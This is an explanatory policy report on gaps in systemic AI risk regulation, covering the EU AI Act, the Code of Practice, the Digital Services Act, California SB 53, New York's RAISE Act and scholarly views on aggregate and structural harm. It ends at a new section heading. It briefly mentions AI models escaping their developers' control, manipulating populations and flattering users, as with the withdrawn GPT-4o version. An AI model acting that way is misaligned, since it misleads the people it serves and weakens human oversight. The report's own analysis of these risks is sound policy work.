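# Gaps in Current Policy on Systemic AI Risks

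## What systemic AI risk means and which rules address it

Systemic AI risk is the risk that AI causes large-scale harm to a society or its institutions, beyond the sum of the harms to individuals. A criminal who clones a grandson's voice to empty a pensioner's bank account harms one person, and fraud law covers the crime. If cloned voices became so common that judges, reporters and voters stopped trusting recordings, everyone would be worse off, including people no one had tried to deceive.

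Lawmakers have begun to write rules for these wider harms. The European Union has gone furthest, with its 2024 law on artificial intelligence (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the AI Act) and an earlier law on online platforms. Three US states have passed laws on the most powerful models. People disagree about how much of the risk these rules cover, partly because economists and EU lawmakers use the word "systemic" differently.

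### Two meanings of systemic risk

In finance, systemic risk is the danger that one failure spreads until the whole system breaks. Banks lend to one another and hold many of the same assets. When one of them cannot pay, its creditors lose money, some of them fail in turn, and depositors at healthy banks start to withdraw their savings. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) traces the idea through the economic literature. One of the most cited definitions, by Kaufman and Scott, is "the risk or probability of breakdowns in an entire system", as opposed to the failure of single parts. This definition grew out of research on the bank runs of the 1930s, when local failures set off others throughout the financial system. Schwarcz's later definition describes how the breakdown spreads, with an event starting a series of losses that runs from one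 institution or market to the next.

The EU adopted this meaning early in its financial law. A 1998 directive on payment and settlement systems was meant to limit such knock-on failures. After the 2008 financial crisis, the EU defined systemic risk in the regulation that set up the European Systemic Risk Board, as a risk of disruption to the financial system that could seriously damage the wider economy.

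The concept of systemic risk in EU technology law emphasizes the scale of harm to society and does not require a system to collapse. The AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". These models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, can do many kinds of task, and companies can build them into many products. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, due to either the model's reach or actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". Its effects must be able to spread at scale through the value chain, meaning the businesses that build on the model.

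The EU's law on platforms, the Digital Services Act (DSA), lists four kinds of systemic risk rather than giving a single definition. Hacker and colleagues describe these as the spread of illegal content, damage to fundamental rights, damage to civic debate and elections, and harm to minors and public well-being. The difference in drafting affects what each law covers.

The two meanings overlap. If hundreds of hospitals and banks relied on one model and it failed, the failure would be systemic in the economist's sense and probably in the lawmaker's too. A slow decline of trust in the news could be systemic in the lawmaker's sense even if every newspaper, bank and ministry stayed open.

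### What researchers count as systemic AI risks

Academics have described many different risks as systemic. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) uses the AI Act's definition and identifies 13 categories of risk from a review of 86 papers. To select the papers, three reviewers independently screened the titles and abstracts of 1,781 documents found through three academic databases and resolved disagreements by discussion.

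Four of the categories concern politics and public knowledge. "Democracy" covers the erosion of democratic processes and of trust in institutions, and "information" covers large-scale influence on how people communicate and learn. "Power" covers the concentration of military, economic or political power among those who control AI. "Governance" covers the failure of oversight because AI is complex and changes quickly.

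Three more categories are discrimination, fundamental rights and the economy. The economic category ranges from job losses to an unstable financial system. "Control" is the risk that AI acts against human interests. "Security" covers cyberwar, arms races and geopolitical instability, while "warfare" covers AI's effect on nuclear, chemical, biological and radiological weapons. The remaining categories are the environment, harms to non-humans (animals, and AI that might be able to suffer) and irreversible change to social structures, norms and relationships.

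Uuk and colleagues describe their paper as "purely descriptive". They listed the categories alphabetically and did not judge how likely or plausible any of the risks is, so a risk's inclusion shows only that scholars have written about it. The review is also a first version, based on a rapid reading of English-language papers, some of which were not peer reviewed.

Uuk and colleagues found that systemic risks rarely have a single source and tend to build up over time. They count 50 contributing sources, including gaps in knowledge, the difficulty of noticing harm and unclear responsibility. In an example from the literature they cite, many subtle manipulations in political messaging could together change the result of an election, even though none of them violated any one voter's rights. This is aggregate harm, which arises from many acts together though each act alone is harmless or lawful.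 Courts and regulators usually begin with an act and the person who committed it, so aggregate harm is hard for them to address.

### Shared reality and the balance of power

*Shaping the synthetic society*, published in October 2024, gives a much shorter list of threats and sorts them by the part of society they damage. It appeared in Compact, a professional journal of the Dutch branch of KPMG, the international accounting and consulting group. KPMG also published an extract on its own website.

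Compact places systemic risk between operational risks, such as a biased or inaccurate system that harms particular people, and existential risk, the threat to human survival. The article described existential risk as still science fiction. It also described the line between operational and systemic risk as blurred, because a fault in one application can become a problem for a whole society if a government or a very large platform runs it. Others draw the line between systemic and existential risk differently. The taxonomy by Uuk and colleagues includes loss of control over AI as one of its 13 categories, and EU rules now treat it as a systemic risk.

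Compact argues that AI mostly worsens problems that already existed. People spread lies long before they could forge videos, and they would continue if forged videos disappeared. The article therefore uses the term "AI-reinforced threats" and identifies nine of them at three levels.

The most fundamental level is shared reality, the basic facts that members of a society can agree on and check together. Here Compact sees two threats:

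- Data-driven deception is the use of cheap, realistic synthetic text, sound and video to mislead or impersonate. In 2024 the victims were still mainly individuals, through voice-cloning scams and forged pornography. The article's worry was about political and military use, for instance forged footage that incites racial violence or disrupts a chain of command.
- "Machine-in-the-middle" refers to the companies that run the channels between people. Such a company can decide what each person sees, and so two people may no longer be looking at the same thing. Personalised pricing is one case: when every shopper sees a different price, the market no longer has a common price by which buyers and sellers can steer.

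Next comes the balance of power, meaning how the ability to make others comply is spread among citizens, companies, branches of government and states. A ruler or an employer who wants to control many people ordinarily needs the cooperation of many others. Automation reduces that need, and surveillance and weapons are where Compact expects the effect to show:

- Mass surveillance, which the article names "the modern panopticon" after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building whose occupants might be under watch at any moment. Face recognition extends what a state can monitor. Employers and sellers can use similar tools, and Amazon's monitoring of its workers is one of the article's examples.
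- Autonomous armament, which covers physical weapons and highly automated hacking tools. An attacker who risks few lives of its own may turn to violence sooner, and rival states may race to arm.

The third level covers five threats to the rights and well-being of large groups. Automated decisions may leave people with nobody to appeal to, as in the Dutch social benefits scandal. Statistical systems may work badly for people who differ from the average. Societies may grow so dependent on technology that people lose skills they need when it fails. Generative AI can take the value of other people's intellectual property, and personalised services can exploit psychological weaknesses to the point of addiction.

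The article describes four kinds of intervention against these threats, loosely adapted from the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig. Cultural interventions work on values and knowledge through public debate, education, voluntary agreements and independent investigations, and are the only kind that can happen without the state. Governance interventions change the market and the position of the actors in it. Examples include stronger regulators, state-backed alternatives such as the Dutch language model GPT-NL and, at the extreme, nationalising or breaking up a company. Engineering interventions set rules for how developers build AI, such as compulsory risk assessments or technical standards. Outcome interventions address the uses of AI and their consequences by banning a practice such as social scoring, revising older law or negotiating a treaty.

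To choose among them, Compact proposes intervening quickly and strongly wherever AI directly threatens the working of the democratic state. By that standard, shared reality and the balance of power deserve precaution, including outright bans, because damage to either could end democracy through elections or war. Elsewhere, society can usually tolerate some trial and error.

The article then compared how critical each threat was with how strong the existing European measures were. Deception and autonomous weapons ranked worst because both posed grave risks and the measures against them were weak. Mass surveillance ranked third because more safeguards existed, especially limits on what governments may do.

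This ranking deserves only moderate weight. Compact calls it "a high-level assessment only", meant to show where to look first, and it rests on judgement rather than measurements of harm. KPMG also has a commercial interest in the subject, because it has a responsible AI team and the article advises organisations to adopt the kinds of risk assessments and governance practices that consultants help set up. Most importantly, the ranking dates from 2024. The AI Act had come into force only that August and none of its duties yet applied, so the ranking could not reflect how the law worked in practice. It can now be checked against two years of events.

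### Three ways in which policy can fall short

In its extract, KPMG reported concerns about the "scope and effectiveness" of the measures against most threats. For some threats, it also reported a separate problem, a lack of the "consensus and norms" that action depends on.

A scope gap is a risk that no rule in force covers. California's law on frontier AI gives an example: it defines catastrophic risk by more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident, and a gradual loss of agreement about facts falls outside it. (That makes a hole in one law. It is a scope gap in the full sense only where no other law fills it.)

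An effectiveness gap is a risk that a rule covers but does not reduce enough, because the measure fails or nobody enforces it. Compact's example is European data privacy before the General Data Protection Regulation, when penalties were so weak that a company could profit by ignoring the rules.

A norm is missing when there is no agreement on what conduct is acceptable, so no rule can be settled. For instance, states have not agreed on how far a weapon may select and attack targets without a human decision.

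A remedy for one of these shortfalls may not fix another. A second law against forged videos achieves nothing if the authorities do not enforce the existing one, and a parliament cannot write a clear law against manipulation if its members disagree about when persuasion becomes manipulation. The same risk can also involve more than one shortfall. For example, a law may cover only some of the companies involved and work badly on those it does cover.

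### The main instruments

Seven instruments matter most for systemic AI risk: four from the EU, two from US states, and one international treaty. Several single out frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. They identify these models by the amount of computation used to train them, for lack of a better measure.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Central duty | Status in December 2026 |
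|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act (EU, 2024) | Companies and public bodies that provide or use AI in the EU, with extra duties for providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | For those models: evaluate and test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the models secure | Partly applicable; duties on general-purpose models since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
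| General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, "the Code" (EU, 2025) | Model providers that choose to sign | Under the safety chapter: assess and limit four specified systemic risks | In use; voluntary, as a way to show compliance with the AI Act |
| Digital Services Act (EU, 2022) | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | Assess and reduce the systemic risks of their services | In force |
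| Digital Markets Act (EU, 2022) | "Gatekeepers", very large platforms that the European Commission designates | Keep markets open to rivals and business users, for example by not favouring their own services | In force; gatekeepers have had to comply since March 2024 |
| SB 53 (California, 2025) | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; fuller duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework (large developers); report critical safety incidents within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
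| RAISE Act (New York, 2025) | The same classes of developer, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Publish and follow a safety framework (large developers); report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Signed; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Council of Europe convention on AI (2024) | States and the EU, once they ratify and the treaty takes effect | Keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Not in force |

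The AI Act is the broadest of these laws and has the most complicated timetable. According to a guide in the National Law Review, it bans some practices outright, puts strict duties on "high-risk" uses such as hiring or credit scoring, and sets separate rules for general-purpose models. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and the Commission can designate others. In July 2026 the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act, postponing the main high-risk rules to December 2027 and, for AI inside regulated products, to August 2028. The dates for the general-purpose rules did not change.

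The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises those models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Act's transparency rules began to apply the same day. They require chatbots to identify themselves as machines, deepfakes to be labelled, and synthetic content to carry marks that software can detect.

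Every signatory of the Code's safety chapter must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation, the strategic distortion of the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers, is the risk most closely related to shared reality. A separate EU code covers the marking and labelling of AI-generated content. Help Net Security reported that more than 180 organisations had signed it when the Commission released its first list of signatories. Signing that code does not commit them to any action on loss of control or cyberattacks.

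The DSA and the Digital Markets Act apply to AI through the platforms that offer it. In January 2026 the Commission used the DSA to open a formal investigation of the social network X over its AI tool Grok, after sexualised fake images appeared on X. The Digital Markets Act, a competition law, is the one of the seven that most directly addresses the economic power of large technology companies, though its drafters were thinking more about app stores and search engines than about AI models.

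The American laws cover a narrower range of risks. *California SB 53* (2025), available in AGORA, a database of AI laws, defines catastrophic risk to include only incidents in which a frontier model helps create a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control. Large developers must write, publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they will assess and limit these risks. They must also send California summaries of the risks from models they use only internally.

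Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that an amendment cut the maximum penalties in New York's law by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which brought the law closer to California's. New York kept a much shorter deadline than California for reporting incidents. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which also starts in 2027 and requires independent audits of whether developers comply.

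The AI convention of the Council of Europe, a 46-state human rights organisation separate from the EU, comes closest to naming the harms at issue. It requires parties to ensure that AI is not used to undermine democratic institutions and processes, according to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*. The convention does not bind anyone yet, and the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, but only one ratification, by the EU in May 2026.

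The Council of Europe's AI treaty can take effect no sooner than three months after five parties ratify it, including at least three Council members, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. The EU is not a Council member, so its ratification would not count toward those three. Even if four more parties ratified before the end of December 2026, the treaty could not take effect before April 2027. It may change little for companies in the EU, because the EU has declared that it will apply the treaty to private business through the AI Act.

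### Three views of what should follow

People who agree on what these rules contain still disagree about what governments should do next. Some would limit AI-specific rules to severe harms that investigators can trace to a particular model, such as help with a biological weapon. Others want the law to cover society-wide effects too, including slow ones that no single company or user causes. Still others would rely first on existing law and on resilience, a society's ability to absorb and recover from harm whatever its source.

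## The case for limiting AI rules to severe harms traceable to a model

Supporters of narrow rules want AI law to bind only the few companies that build frontier models, and only for severe harms: biological and similar weapons, large cyberattacks, and loss of human control over an AI system. They do not usually deny that AI could damage public debate or concentrate power, but they think a law on frontier models is the wrong tool for those problems.

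Parts of this case come from the independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whom the European Commission appointed to chair the drafting of the Code's safety chapter. In a statement of purpose accompanying the Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, published in July 2025, they wrote that they had drafted the chapter for only about 5 to 15 companies. They feared that hundreds of models would soon exceed the AI Act's computing threshold, and they asked the Commission to confine the duties to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities". They only partly share the narrow view, since their own chapter includes harmful manipulation.

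The California Legislature took a similar position in *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). The bill's opening findings identify the same dangers and state a wish to avoid burdening smaller companies that are behind the frontier.

Two developers published fuller versions in June 2026. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) says the primary goal of a safety law should be to reduce the most severe risks. Under its proposal, a federal body would evaluate the most capable models before release but could not block them. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would let the government block or deter a release, but only over biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, or automated research that could speed up the other three.

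Anthropic and OpenAI both have a stake in the outcome. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its own dominance. Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticized OpenAI's paper, calling its narrow definition of safety defensible but also convenient because it shifts work from developers to the government.

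Put together, the argument has six steps:

1. Companies and regulators can test for these harms before they release a model.
2. If a harm occurs, investigators can trace it to a company that could have prevented it.
3. The harm may be permanent, so it is worth acting early.
4. A regulator can enforce a short list of duties on a small number of companies.
5. The regulator never has to judge anyone's opinions.
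6. A legislature will pass such a law.

### What a test can measure

Testing works best when the danger lies in what a model can do for one user. In an uplift study, researchers give some people a model and others only ordinary tools, set both groups the same task, and compare the results. OpenAI uses the same logic for biological and chemical risk. A model reaches its "high" threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of 12 companies' policies by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models.

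Cyberattack skills are even easier to observe, because researchers can check whether a software flaw identified by a model is real. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* reports that the company's Claude Mythos Preview model found thousands of serious flaws.

CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, describes how the Code builds such tests into a procedure. A company first sets measurable levels of risk, then evaluates the model against them and adds safeguards until the remaining risk is acceptable. The company chooses what counts as acceptable, but because it must choose beforehand, it cannot easily relax the limit when a release date approaches.

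A company can test persuasion too, by checking whether people change their minds after talking to a model. But the result is a poor guide to the effect on a society. Suppose a model changes the vote of one user in fifty. With 5,000 users it moves 100 votes, and with 5 million it moves 100,000, which could decide a close national election. If half of those 100,000 votes move in each direction, the net effect is roughly zero. The model and its test score are the same in all three cases, but the effect depends on how many people use the model, who they are, and which way it pushes them. A provider can also change a model's political slant after the test.

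Shifts in power raise the same difficulty. Testing a model's coding or planning skill cannot show whether its maker will become the only supplier to a country's ministries, or whether a police force will use the model to sift through location records. Those outcomes depend on contracts, rival products and the law.

Severe harms also depend on the setting in which a model is used, though less than systemic harms do. OpenAI wants companies to fit their risk assessments to the way they deploy a model, and wants federal agencies to use only systems that evaluators have examined with their safeguards in place. A developer controls most of those safeguards and can include them in a test, but it cannot reproduce an electorate in a laboratory.

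This step does not work well for loss of control. Khan points out that there is no accepted way to measure loss of control, or how much AI is speeding up its own development, although both are central to OpenAI's plan. Evaluators have no agreed method even for weapons and cyberattacks. Measurability therefore cannot explain why loss of control belongs on the list and manipulation does not. Supporters have to argue instead that loss of control could be so severe that a poor test is better than none.

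### Tracing a harm to a company

The case is much stronger on attribution. SB 53's single-incident test also requires a frontier model to have materially contributed to the harm, and it excludes information that people could have found elsewhere. After such an incident, investigators can ask which model the attacker used, what its developer knew, and whether the developer followed its published safety framework. The duties are just as definite, since it is clear whether a company reported an incident on time.

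Aggregate harm cannot be traced to a single model. If trust in the news fell over ten years, politicians, broadcasters, platforms, several AI models and millions of users might all have contributed. Penalizing one developer might then be unfair and change nothing.

Attribution will become harder as dangerous abilities spread. Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, warns in Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026) that attackers "don't need the most advanced frontier models to cause real harm". The California Legislature anticipated this problem, noting in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day need a separate law. Rules for a dozen companies may therefore cover a shrinking share of the cyber risk.

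### Permanent harms and slow ones

Nobody can recall a pathogen once it is spreading, or a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) once thieves have copied them. Anthropic cites the difficulty of reversing harms as one reason for choosing its four risks. Waiting for proof of harm before making rules is riskier when the harm cannot be undone.

Supporters can argue that waiting to regulate slower harms is less burdensome and makes for better law. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, recalls that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew quite what form even the catastrophic risks would take, so a detailed law would probably have imposed pointless requirements and missed the main dangers. Anthropic therefore supported disclosure rules first and asked for binding tests once it thought the risks had arrived. A legislature could likewise wait before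 regulating AI's effects on public opinion.

That reasoning also assumes that people can still correct a slow harm once they have noticed it. This is plausible for a flood of poor synthetic images, but much less so when the harm is that some people gain power, because they can use that power to prevent the correction. Amodei also cites the Collingridge dilemma, the idea that a technology's effects are often hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily. The dilemma is a reason to avoid both hasty rules and waiting.

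Amodei's essay warns that AI could allow a sudden seizure of power, and notes that companies have captured states before. Rather than wait, it proposes separate remedies for these risks: a ban on the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons, an end to government purchases of bulk personal data, and a right for people facing government action to use AI as capable as the government's. The narrow testing law is one part of this much larger programme, and the case for keeping it narrow is weaker if nobody enacts the rest.

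### Enforcement without judging opinions

Rules that cover only a short list of harms suit a small regulator. The Code's chairs wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people to supervise perhaps 15 companies. Their drafting principles in the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) called for specific measures so that companies would know how to comply.

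Some duties on a short list are still unclear, however. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored all the companies it studied below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and found that they often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable". Most scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, a weakness of working from a fixed list.

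Narrow rules also keep regulators away from politics. An agency needs biologists to check whether a model can help make a virus, but to check whether a model distorts public belief, it has to decide what undistorted belief would look like. A government could use that power to punish answers it dislikes. The developers' papers do not make this argument explicitly, but the safeguards they describe would limit such abuse. Among the options that Anthropic lists, the agency could act only on specified violations, could not favour or penalise a developer on unrelated grounds, and would face court review.

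Benifei, Artigas, Voss and colleagues (2025), who negotiated the AI Act, are on the other side of the debate, but their *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* illustrates the worry. They objected to a draft of the Code that made it voluntary to assess risks to democracy and fundamental rights, which they insisted was "never the intention". The first danger they listed was that the providers of the most influential models might "adopt more extreme political positions". If assessing that risk were mandatory, some official would have to decide which positions were extreme.

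This is a good reason to be wary of rules about what models say. It is a weak argument against rules that don't require judging anyone's opinions, such as limits on how much personal data a police force may buy.

### Whether only a narrow law can pass

California offers the best evidence for the political step. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill on frontier models. A year later he signed SB 53, which had passed its final Senate vote 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *SB 53* (2025), called the new bill "much narrower than its predecessor". In response to opposition, lawmakers had dropped mandatory audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

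But SB 1047 also focused on catastrophic harm. The two bills differed mainly in how much they required of developers, so the veto suggests that heavy requirements can defeat a bill but offers little evidence about whether a longer list of harms would. The EU did pass a law whose definition of systemic risk includes effects on society as a whole.

### Orphan risks

A narrow law leaves other harms for someone else to address, and its supporters are vague about who that would be. The Code's chairs described their work as only part of a wider regime. OpenAI would let states legislate on matters such as youth protection, electricity and AI education, while Anthropic mentions child safety and consumer protection. These are only examples, but neither set includes elections or a shared view of the facts. Khan makes the same complaint about nearer-term harms such as fraud and discrimination, and OpenAI's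 paper names no regime for those.

Andrew Maynard, a scholar of risk and innovation, calls such harms "orphan risks". In *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence*, posted on the site Future of Being Human in July 2026, Maynard compared the safety and compliance documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published between 2023 and 2026. (The paper is a preprint, which Maynard rewrote from a draft by Anthropic's Fable 5 model.)

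Maynard identifies four filters that determine which risks a company keeps in its voluntary framework: whether it can measure the risk, how severe the harm would be, whether an auditor could check the work, and how much managing the risk would disadvantage it against competitors. Manipulation tends to fail these filters. Companies describe it fluently when the law requires them to, but most leave it out of their voluntary frameworks. OpenAI, for instance, dropped persuasion from its own framework in 2025 and covered harmful manipulation in a compliance document a year later. Maynard calls the gap between a company's own list of risks and the regulators' list the "safety differential".

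METR's December 2025 comparison supports this. Of the 12 companies whose policies it examined, only Google DeepMind and NVIDIA listed manipulation among the risks they covered. A supporter of narrow rules could accept all of this and still argue that it is sensible to select risks by measurability and severity. Selecting them by competitive cost is harder to defend, because a harm is no less serious when it is expensive to manage.

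The stronger reply is that a vague duty produces paperwork rather than safety. Amodei reports that under Anthropic's voluntary policy, requirements that turn out to matter very little can take up 95% of the compliance effort, while the policy omits some of the biggest risks. Laws are much harder to amend than a company's own policy. Filodiritto's *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis* used large-scale manipulation as an example of how much an early draft of the Code left to each provider's judgement. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* describes signatories still discussing how to identify manipulation scenarios after the Code was finished. OpenAI calls its own work on the subject exploratory.

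The reply is a good argument against giving model makers an undefined duty, but it does not show that nobody should be responsible for the harm. Short lists of severe harms can evidently produce paperwork too, since Amodei's experience came from a policy on catastrophic risks. Maynard's evidence shows that law changes what companies write down, but not that it makes their models less manipulative. The Code could provide a better test, because its signatories now have to assess manipulation before each major release. The duty is doing some good if those assessments lead some signatories to alter a model or delay a launch, but if several generations of models pass without a single change, the criticism that it produces only paperwork will be hard to rebut.

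## The case for rules on society-wide effects

The main reason people want wider rules, covering how institutions, platforms and whole markets use AI, is that neither testing a model nor checking its answers would detect aggregate harm. They do not usually object to testing frontier models for dangerous skills.

### Harm to a society and harm to its members

In *Beyond the individual*, the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha (2021) distinguishes three kinds of harm, using biased face recognition as an example. If the police arrest an innocent man because software mistook him for someone else, he suffers individual harm. If the software makes this mistake mostly with people of colour, the sum of their injuries is collective harm. Societal harm is damage to an interest that everyone shares, including people who were never scanned. In this example, it is the interest in living in a society that treats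 its citizens equally.

European law relies heavily on injured individuals to bring a case, but Smuha argues that they often will not, for several reasons. They may never learn that an algorithm affected them, or they may have lost too little to justify the cost of a lawsuit. Some will have agreed to the practice in return for a useful service, although a company can use their data to influence people who never agreed to it. Those who want to sue may struggle to identify whom to sue, because the harm can build up over years and involve many suppliers, agencies and users.

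Supporters of narrow rules treat this difficulty as a reason to keep such harms out of AI law. Smuha looks to environmental law, which faced the same problem. Regulators can limit each factory's emissions without proving that they made a particular person ill. EU law requires an assessment of a project's likely environmental effects, with public participation, before the authorities approve it. The European Environment Agency collects and publishes independent information. The Aarhus Convention, an international treaty, gives members of the public rights to see environmental information, comment on decisions and challenge unlawful ones in court, without showing any harm to themselves.

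Smuha acknowledges that the analogy is weak in one respect, since the rule of law, unlike soot in the air, has no unit of measurement. One option is to break it into parts and measure those, as the World Justice Project does in its Rule of Law Index. Such an index might show that a country's courts had become less independent, but not how much AI had contributed, so it would be more useful for public monitoring than for deciding whom to fine.

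### Risks that come from the situation

Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019) that most discussions of AI risk focus on either a malicious user or a faulty system. Both approaches focus on the last step before the harm. A technology can also cause harm by changing people's incentives, which Zwetsloot and Dafoe call structural risk.

One example is the role railways may have played in the First World War. Mobilisation timetables interlocked so tightly that governments had to decide quickly and call up everyone or no one. This put pressure even on leaders who only wanted to defend their countries. Historians still debate how much the railways mattered, but on this account the trains ran as intended and nobody misused them.

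Zwetsloot and Dafoe ask whether a risk would shrink if one person or company behaved better. A more careful engineer might prevent an accident, but where competition pushes everyone in the same direction, better behavior by one of them may leave the risk almost unchanged. They compare this to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep can be more useful than asking what set it off. In a competitive market, for instance, a developer that makes its chatbot less flattering may lose users to a rival. A rule that applies to every competitor removes that disadvantage.

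The categories overlap because an accident can have structural causes. The Uber self-driving car that killed someone in 2018 had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had turned off the emergency brake because they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive. Commentators at first blamed the car's vision system. A later essay, *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, concedes that a category for risks with especially important structural causes would have vague boundaries. Structural risk is therefore more useful as a guide for investigators than as a definition in a statute.

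### Four criteria and four levels

Hacker and colleagues offer something closer to a checklist. Drawing on finance, nuclear safety and the study of complex systems, they propose four criteria for judging whether a risk is systemic:

1. Scale: the harm would affect a large part of the system.
2. Collective harm: the damage would exceed the sum of individual injuries, for example because an institution stopped working.
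3. Irreversibility: people might be unable to undo it.
4. Complexity: connections between the parts would let a failure spread in ways that nobody could fully predict.

They also distinguish four levels at which such a risk can arise:

- **One model.** Recruiters, lenders and content moderators all build on the same biased language model, so the same people lose out in each place.
- **Several models.** Financial firms use different models trained on similar data. In a crisis the models all recommend selling at once, and prices fall further.
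- **A model and a platform.** Grok produced sexualised images of people without their consent, and X gave those images a mass audience.
- **A model and an institution.** A police force uses software trained on its own past records to decide where to send patrols. If officers used to over-police a neighbourhood, the software sends them back there.

Testing a single model is most useful at the first level, where it can find the bias. The selling example is harder to test for, because each model's advice might be sensible if the others advised something different. With Grok and the police software, much of the harm depends on how the platform or the police force uses the output.

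Hacker and colleagues tried their criteria on large-scale discrimination, false statements by language models (known as hallucinations) and environmental damage. They exclude isolated errors, even grave ones. ChatGPT once falsely linked a Norwegian man to child murder, and they would not count this as systemic if such cases remained exceptional. But all three of the broad risks qualified, and the criteria come with no numerical thresholds. They tell a regulator what to look for, but a legislature would still have to decide how much harm justifies a legal duty. (Hacker and colleagues also consider the AI Act's own definition too narrow.)

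### Seven failures and what alignment would do about them

One reply is that developers should make better models. Alignment is the work of making a model behave as its developers intend, and a well-aligned model would not lie to voters or discriminate against job applicants. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 working draft by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, examines how far this would help. Yoshua Bengio, who helped chair the drafting of the Code's safety chapter, is one of the paper's 28 authors, though authorship does not imply agreement with every claim.

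The draft describes government as a loop in which citizens send in votes, complaints and comments, institutions turn these into decisions, and citizens respond to the results. It identifies seven ways AI could weaken this loop. According to its analysis, better alignment would not fully remove any of them.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Effect of better alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Belief homogenization | Many people write and think with a few similar models, so public debate contains fewer ways of framing a problem | Current methods cause it, and more of the same would worsen it |
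| Belief reinforcement | Personal assistants agree with their users in private, and opinions harden | Current methods cause it, but training against flattery would ease it |
| Congested bureaucracy | Agencies receive more submissions than their staff can read | Leaves it |
| Epistemic flood | Plausible content arrives faster than anyone can check it | Leaves most of it |
| Unauditable authority | Citizens and courts cannot reconstruct how an AI system reached a decision | Eases part of it |
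| Normative centralization | A government that buys a model also imports its developer's values | Worsens it if the model follows those values more closely |
| Power concentration | Governments and employers need fewer people's cooperation and depend more on AI suppliers | Leaves it |

Alignment does little about congestion or the epistemic flood, because both come from how cheap it is to produce text, sound and video. In January 2024, days before New Hampshire's primary, calls in a fake Joe Biden voice urged an estimated 25,000 of the state's voters to save their vote for November. A model that refused to imitate politicians would have helped then. But journalists and officials also have to check content that turns out to be true, and a model that produces only true content can still produce more than they can check.

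The argument about power is similar. States funded by oil tend to be less accountable than states funded by broad taxation, because their rulers need less from their citizens. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues expect AI to have a comparable effect if it replaces workers, officials and soldiers. Other researchers call a broader version of this process gradual disempowerment. Better alignment could even speed up this process, since employers would trust a reliable model with more jobs.

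Alignment methods directly cause some of the other failures. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, which favours agreeable and uncontroversial answers. OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025, but the incentive to please users remained. Normative centralization arises when alignment succeeds, because the model follows principles its developer wrote, and the voters of the country that bought it had no say in them. Governments with enough computing power can adapt an open model instead. Developers can also ask a representative sample of the public to draft the principles. In early trials, the resulting models were about as safe as the usual ones and less biased.

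Technical research would only partly address unauditable authority. Research that made a model's stated reasoning match its actual reasoning would help a court find out why someone had lost a benefit, but it would not help the court review millions of decisions or obtain information that a supplier withholds as a trade secret.

The evidence for the seven failures is uneven. Congestion and the epistemic flood have concrete precedents, but the forecast about power rests largely on historical analogy. The two failures that concern belief are also in tension, because people would come to sound alike in one and their views would diverge in the other. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues consider these compatible, because people could use similar language while holding increasingly different views. But unless researchers measure language and belief separately, almost any change in public opinion could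 seem to confirm the theory.

### A million lawful comments

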